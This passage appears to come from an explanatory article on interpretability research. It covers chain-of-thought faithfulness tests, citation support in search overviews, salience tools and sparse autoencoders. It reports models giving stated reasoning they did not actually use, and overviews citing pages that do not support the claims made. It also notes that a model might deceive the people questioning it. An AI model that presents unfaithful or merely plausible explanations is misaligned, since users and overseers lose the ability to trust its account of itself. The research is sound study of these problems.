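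One way to test whether a model relies on its stated reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, much as erasure tests do with an input. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably didn't depend on that step, although it may instead have corrected the mistake.

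Another approach is to plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the model's answer changes when researchers remove the hint, the hint affected the answer, and faithful reasoning should have acknowledged it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three language models judge the reasoning and count it as faithful only if it gives the hint as a reason for the answer, not if it mentions the hint and then dismisses it.

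Planted hints give researchers a known cause to look for, but most users don't put suggested answers in their questions. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 study described below, cites a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Success with hints may therefore be weak evidence about other reasoning.

### Questions that can't both have the same answer

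In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts to cause it. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things in opposite orders, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". The team, which included three researchers who worked at Google DeepMind, tested 15 models, including several versions of Gemini.

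One pair of questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model correctly answered "no" and gave as its reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered "no", this time incorrectly, and gave as its reason that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Each argument looks acceptable on its own, so a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the model would drop it when the question was reversed.

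A model can contradict itself by chance, so the researchers set three conditions. They collected ten responses to each question and required a difference of at least 50 percentage points in accuracy between the two questions of a pair. The model also had to show a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of comparison, and the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against this leaning. These are some of the results:

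| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The 0.14% figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro represents seven pairs, and some of those may not be real cases. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous, far more than 0.14%. When they collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more ambiguous questions.

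The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and its stated reasoning would then be genuine but based on different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median over eight models), the only inconsistency was in the facts, such as two release dates for one film. But in 18%, the model kept the facts the same and changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers could also partly predict a model's leaning from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. They consider this preliminary evidence that the models sometimes settle on an answer before reasoning.

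The improvement from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro is large, but it concerns only one kind of fault. A model can be consistent and still give reasons it didn't use, so a rate of 0.14% doesn't show that the other 99.86% of explanations were faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The test did not include the newer Gemini 3 models.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and claimed after "careful examination" that no solution existed for any n of 2 or more. The final answer was right, so checking it would not have exposed the gap. Models trained to reason at length took fewer such shortcuts than ordinary models from the same companies, but the experiment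 did not include Gemini.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it. A user who finds a bad step in a thought summary has good reason to doubt the answer, but finding none is little evidence that the answer is right. Users can also run the test themselves by reversing a comparison and asking again, which takes a few seconds and works even when the raw thoughts are hidden.

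### Causes found by editing the question

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to ordinary conversations. The researchers ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collected 30 responses to each. A second model looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what had caused it.

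In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's freely downloadable models, to explain the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplied a random fraction by the first input, rounded down and added the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to treat 10 as an upper limit.

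The researchers ran most of their tests with written reasoning switched off. When they tested models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from that reasoning, including cases of unfaithful reasoning. These prompts contained no planted hints. The results support Arcuschin and colleagues' conclusion with newer models and more varied requests. They can't show how often ordinary reasoning is unfaithful, because the researchers found the examples by searching for odd behaviour.

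### How often a link supports the sentence

Links have one advantage over written reasoning, since a user can open the page and look for the claim. Several groups have automated this check on a large scale. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews on more than 4,000 difficult factual questions from an OpenAI test for language models. One model judged whether each answer was correct, and another judged whether the cited pages supported each sentence. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi did the work for the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

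Xu and colleagues checked 55,393 trending searches for AI Overviews in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each claim with its cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. About 4.1% of the claims conflicted with the cited text, and 7.0% did not appear in the text that the software could retrieve.

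In the most recent measurement, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions on 16–18 September 2026. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. After correcting for the judging model's errors, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

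| Study | Questions | Unit checked | Without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | Correct answers | 56% (Gemini 3) |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Single claims | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Cited statements | About 43% |

Part of the difference comes from whether support is measured per claim, per sentence or per answer. If a sentence makes three claims, each with an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one is unsupported is about 30%, and the chance is higher still for a whole answer. The questions also differ. Trending searches are often short, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient's circumstances, so a page that fits every detail may not exist.

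The judging software also makes mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues' software agreed with people on 81 of 100 sampled statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the people found support that the software had missed. The corrected estimate of 56.7% allows for these errors, but it still rests on a small sample. The researchers could also score only about half of the 24,060 statements, partly because some cited pages were unavailable. The rate in everyday use seems likely to fall somewhere between the extremes, and even the lowest figure means that, on average, the links don't support one in ten claims a user reads.

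Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews for health questions against criteria that doctors had written for each question. They found no relationship between how well the links supported an overview and how accurate it was. Oumi's results show that a statement can be true even when its citations don't support it, and a supported statement can be wrong because it repeats an error from the cited page. Xu and colleagues found that a cited website's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claims.

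In the health study, 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. Agnoli and colleagues add that people rarely compare an overview with its sources. Most readers therefore treat the links as a sign that the overview is trustworthy, which is a kind of plausibility.

### Showing which words of a prompt mattered

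Developers who can download a model have other options, because they can see its weights and activations. Google's open-source Learning Interpretability Tool, which PAIR released in 2020 as the Language Interpretability Tool, applies gradient attribution to text. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues described a version for large language models in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024). The developer selects part of the model's output, and the tool colours the earlier text by how strongly it affected that part.

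The tool computes the gradient of the log probability that the model gave to the selected words, with respect to each token's embedding. It scores the token by the gradient's length or by the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, two of the methods that Bastings and colleagues compared on planted shortcuts. If a token's embedding is (2, 1) and its gradient is (3, −4), the gradient's length is 5 and the dot product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so the two settings can rank the same tokens differently.

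A prompt can have thousands of tokens, and a map of them would be as hard to read as a map of pixels, so the tool can add up the scores over words, sentences or paragraphs. If a shopping assistant keeps recommending expensive shoes, the developer might find that one sample conversation in the prompt has a much higher score than the instruction to stay within the customer's budget. The developer could then delete that conversation and run the model again to see whether it was the cause.

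Token salience needs the model's gradients, which Google doesn't provide for Gemini through its ordinary developer service. Developers can use the method with the downloadable Gemma models. It also covers only the prompt's text, so it can't trace an error to a wrong fact the model memorized in training.

### Splitting activations into features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts inside a language model. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal terms and the names of fish, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features. Unlike TCAV, the method doesn't need examples of a concept, because it learns the features from the model's activations on a large amount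 of text.

Google DeepMind released a collection of these autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Training minimizes

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original activations and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, which adds up the active features, each multiplied by its strength. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes every active feature, with λ setting the weight of that second penalty.

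Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of (3, 4), and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reproduce the activations exactly either by using the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, or by using the third direction alone with strength 5. If λ is 1, the penalty is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second, so training favours the second. If the third direction is active mainly in text about cooking, a person or another language model can name it "cooking".

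The name is a guess based on examples, like the names people gave to ACE's groups of image pieces. The reconstruction usually has some error, and whatever it leaves out has no name. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

*Gemma Scope* covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million features. *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, extended the collection to the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also added transcoders, which approximate what a layer computes from its input, so that researchers can follow how features in one layer affect later ones.

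### When a simple probe does better

In March 2025, between the two releases, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). To detect harmful user requests from a model's activations, the team compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, like the probes used to study AlphaZero.

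The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. The classifiers that used only a few features did noticeably worse on those requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only part of the gap. A likely reason for the gap is that no small group of features corresponded exactly to "harmful request", while the probe could learn whatever direction best separated the examples.

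The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a wider change of approach. The team would start from a practical problem, try the simplest method first and judge progress by measurable results, instead of aiming for a complete account of what a network computes. The release of *Gemma Scope 2* that same month is compatible with this decision, because sparse autoencoder features may still suggest ideas to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. A probe can't help at that stage because it needs labelled examples of the concept.

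Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a model's internal features help predict its behaviour. They gave an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change a certain behaviour. In one condition, the agent could also look up the 15 most active features at chosen points in the text, each described in words. The features did not improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools that read activations and give answers in ordinary language. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the agent.

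The tools sometimes revealed useful facts and sometimes misled the agent. Their outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. For one of the language-based tools, the researchers found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the code example, a comparable output would show that the model had represented "maximum" and "range of numbers", which the agent could already guess from the conversation. Earlier studies found these tools useful for uncovering behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so the results may depend on the kind of behaviour.

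For most developers, editing the prompt and rerunning the model is probably the better first step, and it works with both Gemini and Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that one complete automated investigation costs $1 to $2.

### A model that helps its user understand it

All these methods leave the user to interpret the explanation. *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should take an active part. Over a conversation, the model would infer what the user knows and use this to choose what to explain next, while the user would learn how the model works. Been Kim had also worked on TCAV and on the experiment with the grandmasters. Both require users to supply the concepts or work them out from examples, a weakness the proposal addresses.

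A tutor works in much this way, responding to what a player has missed, which a fixed set of puzzles can't do. If a grandmaster had asked why AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 before retreating to e3, a model of this kind might have asked what the grandmaster expected Black to do next. If the answer showed that the grandmaster had overlooked the pawn's advance, the model might then have shown a position in which that advance mattered.

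Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations would be hard to evaluate. Two users would have different conversations and learn different things, so researchers could not score one fixed explanation as they score a saliency map. Kim and colleagues also accept that a conversation is unlikely to cover everything a model does, and they consider the approach less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might deceive the people questioning it.

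A model can mislead a user without intending to. If it learns which explanations satisfy that user, it may get better at giving plausible ones, and people's sense of understanding a model is already a poor guide to how well they can predict its behavior. The model's account of itself also has to be accurate, and Google warns on its help page that Gemini's may not be.

Some evidence suggests that training can improve such accounts. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer, after a conversation, whether a specified edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and in tests with planted hints that they had not trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text had weaker, mixed results. Yes-or-no predictions are easier to check than free-text explanations, because researchers can test a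 prediction by making the edit, while an explanation may be partly right or omit an important cause.

Researchers could use forward simulation to test the conversations that Kim and colleagues propose. They would compare how well people predict the model's responses to edited prompts after a conversation and after seeing only the original answer.
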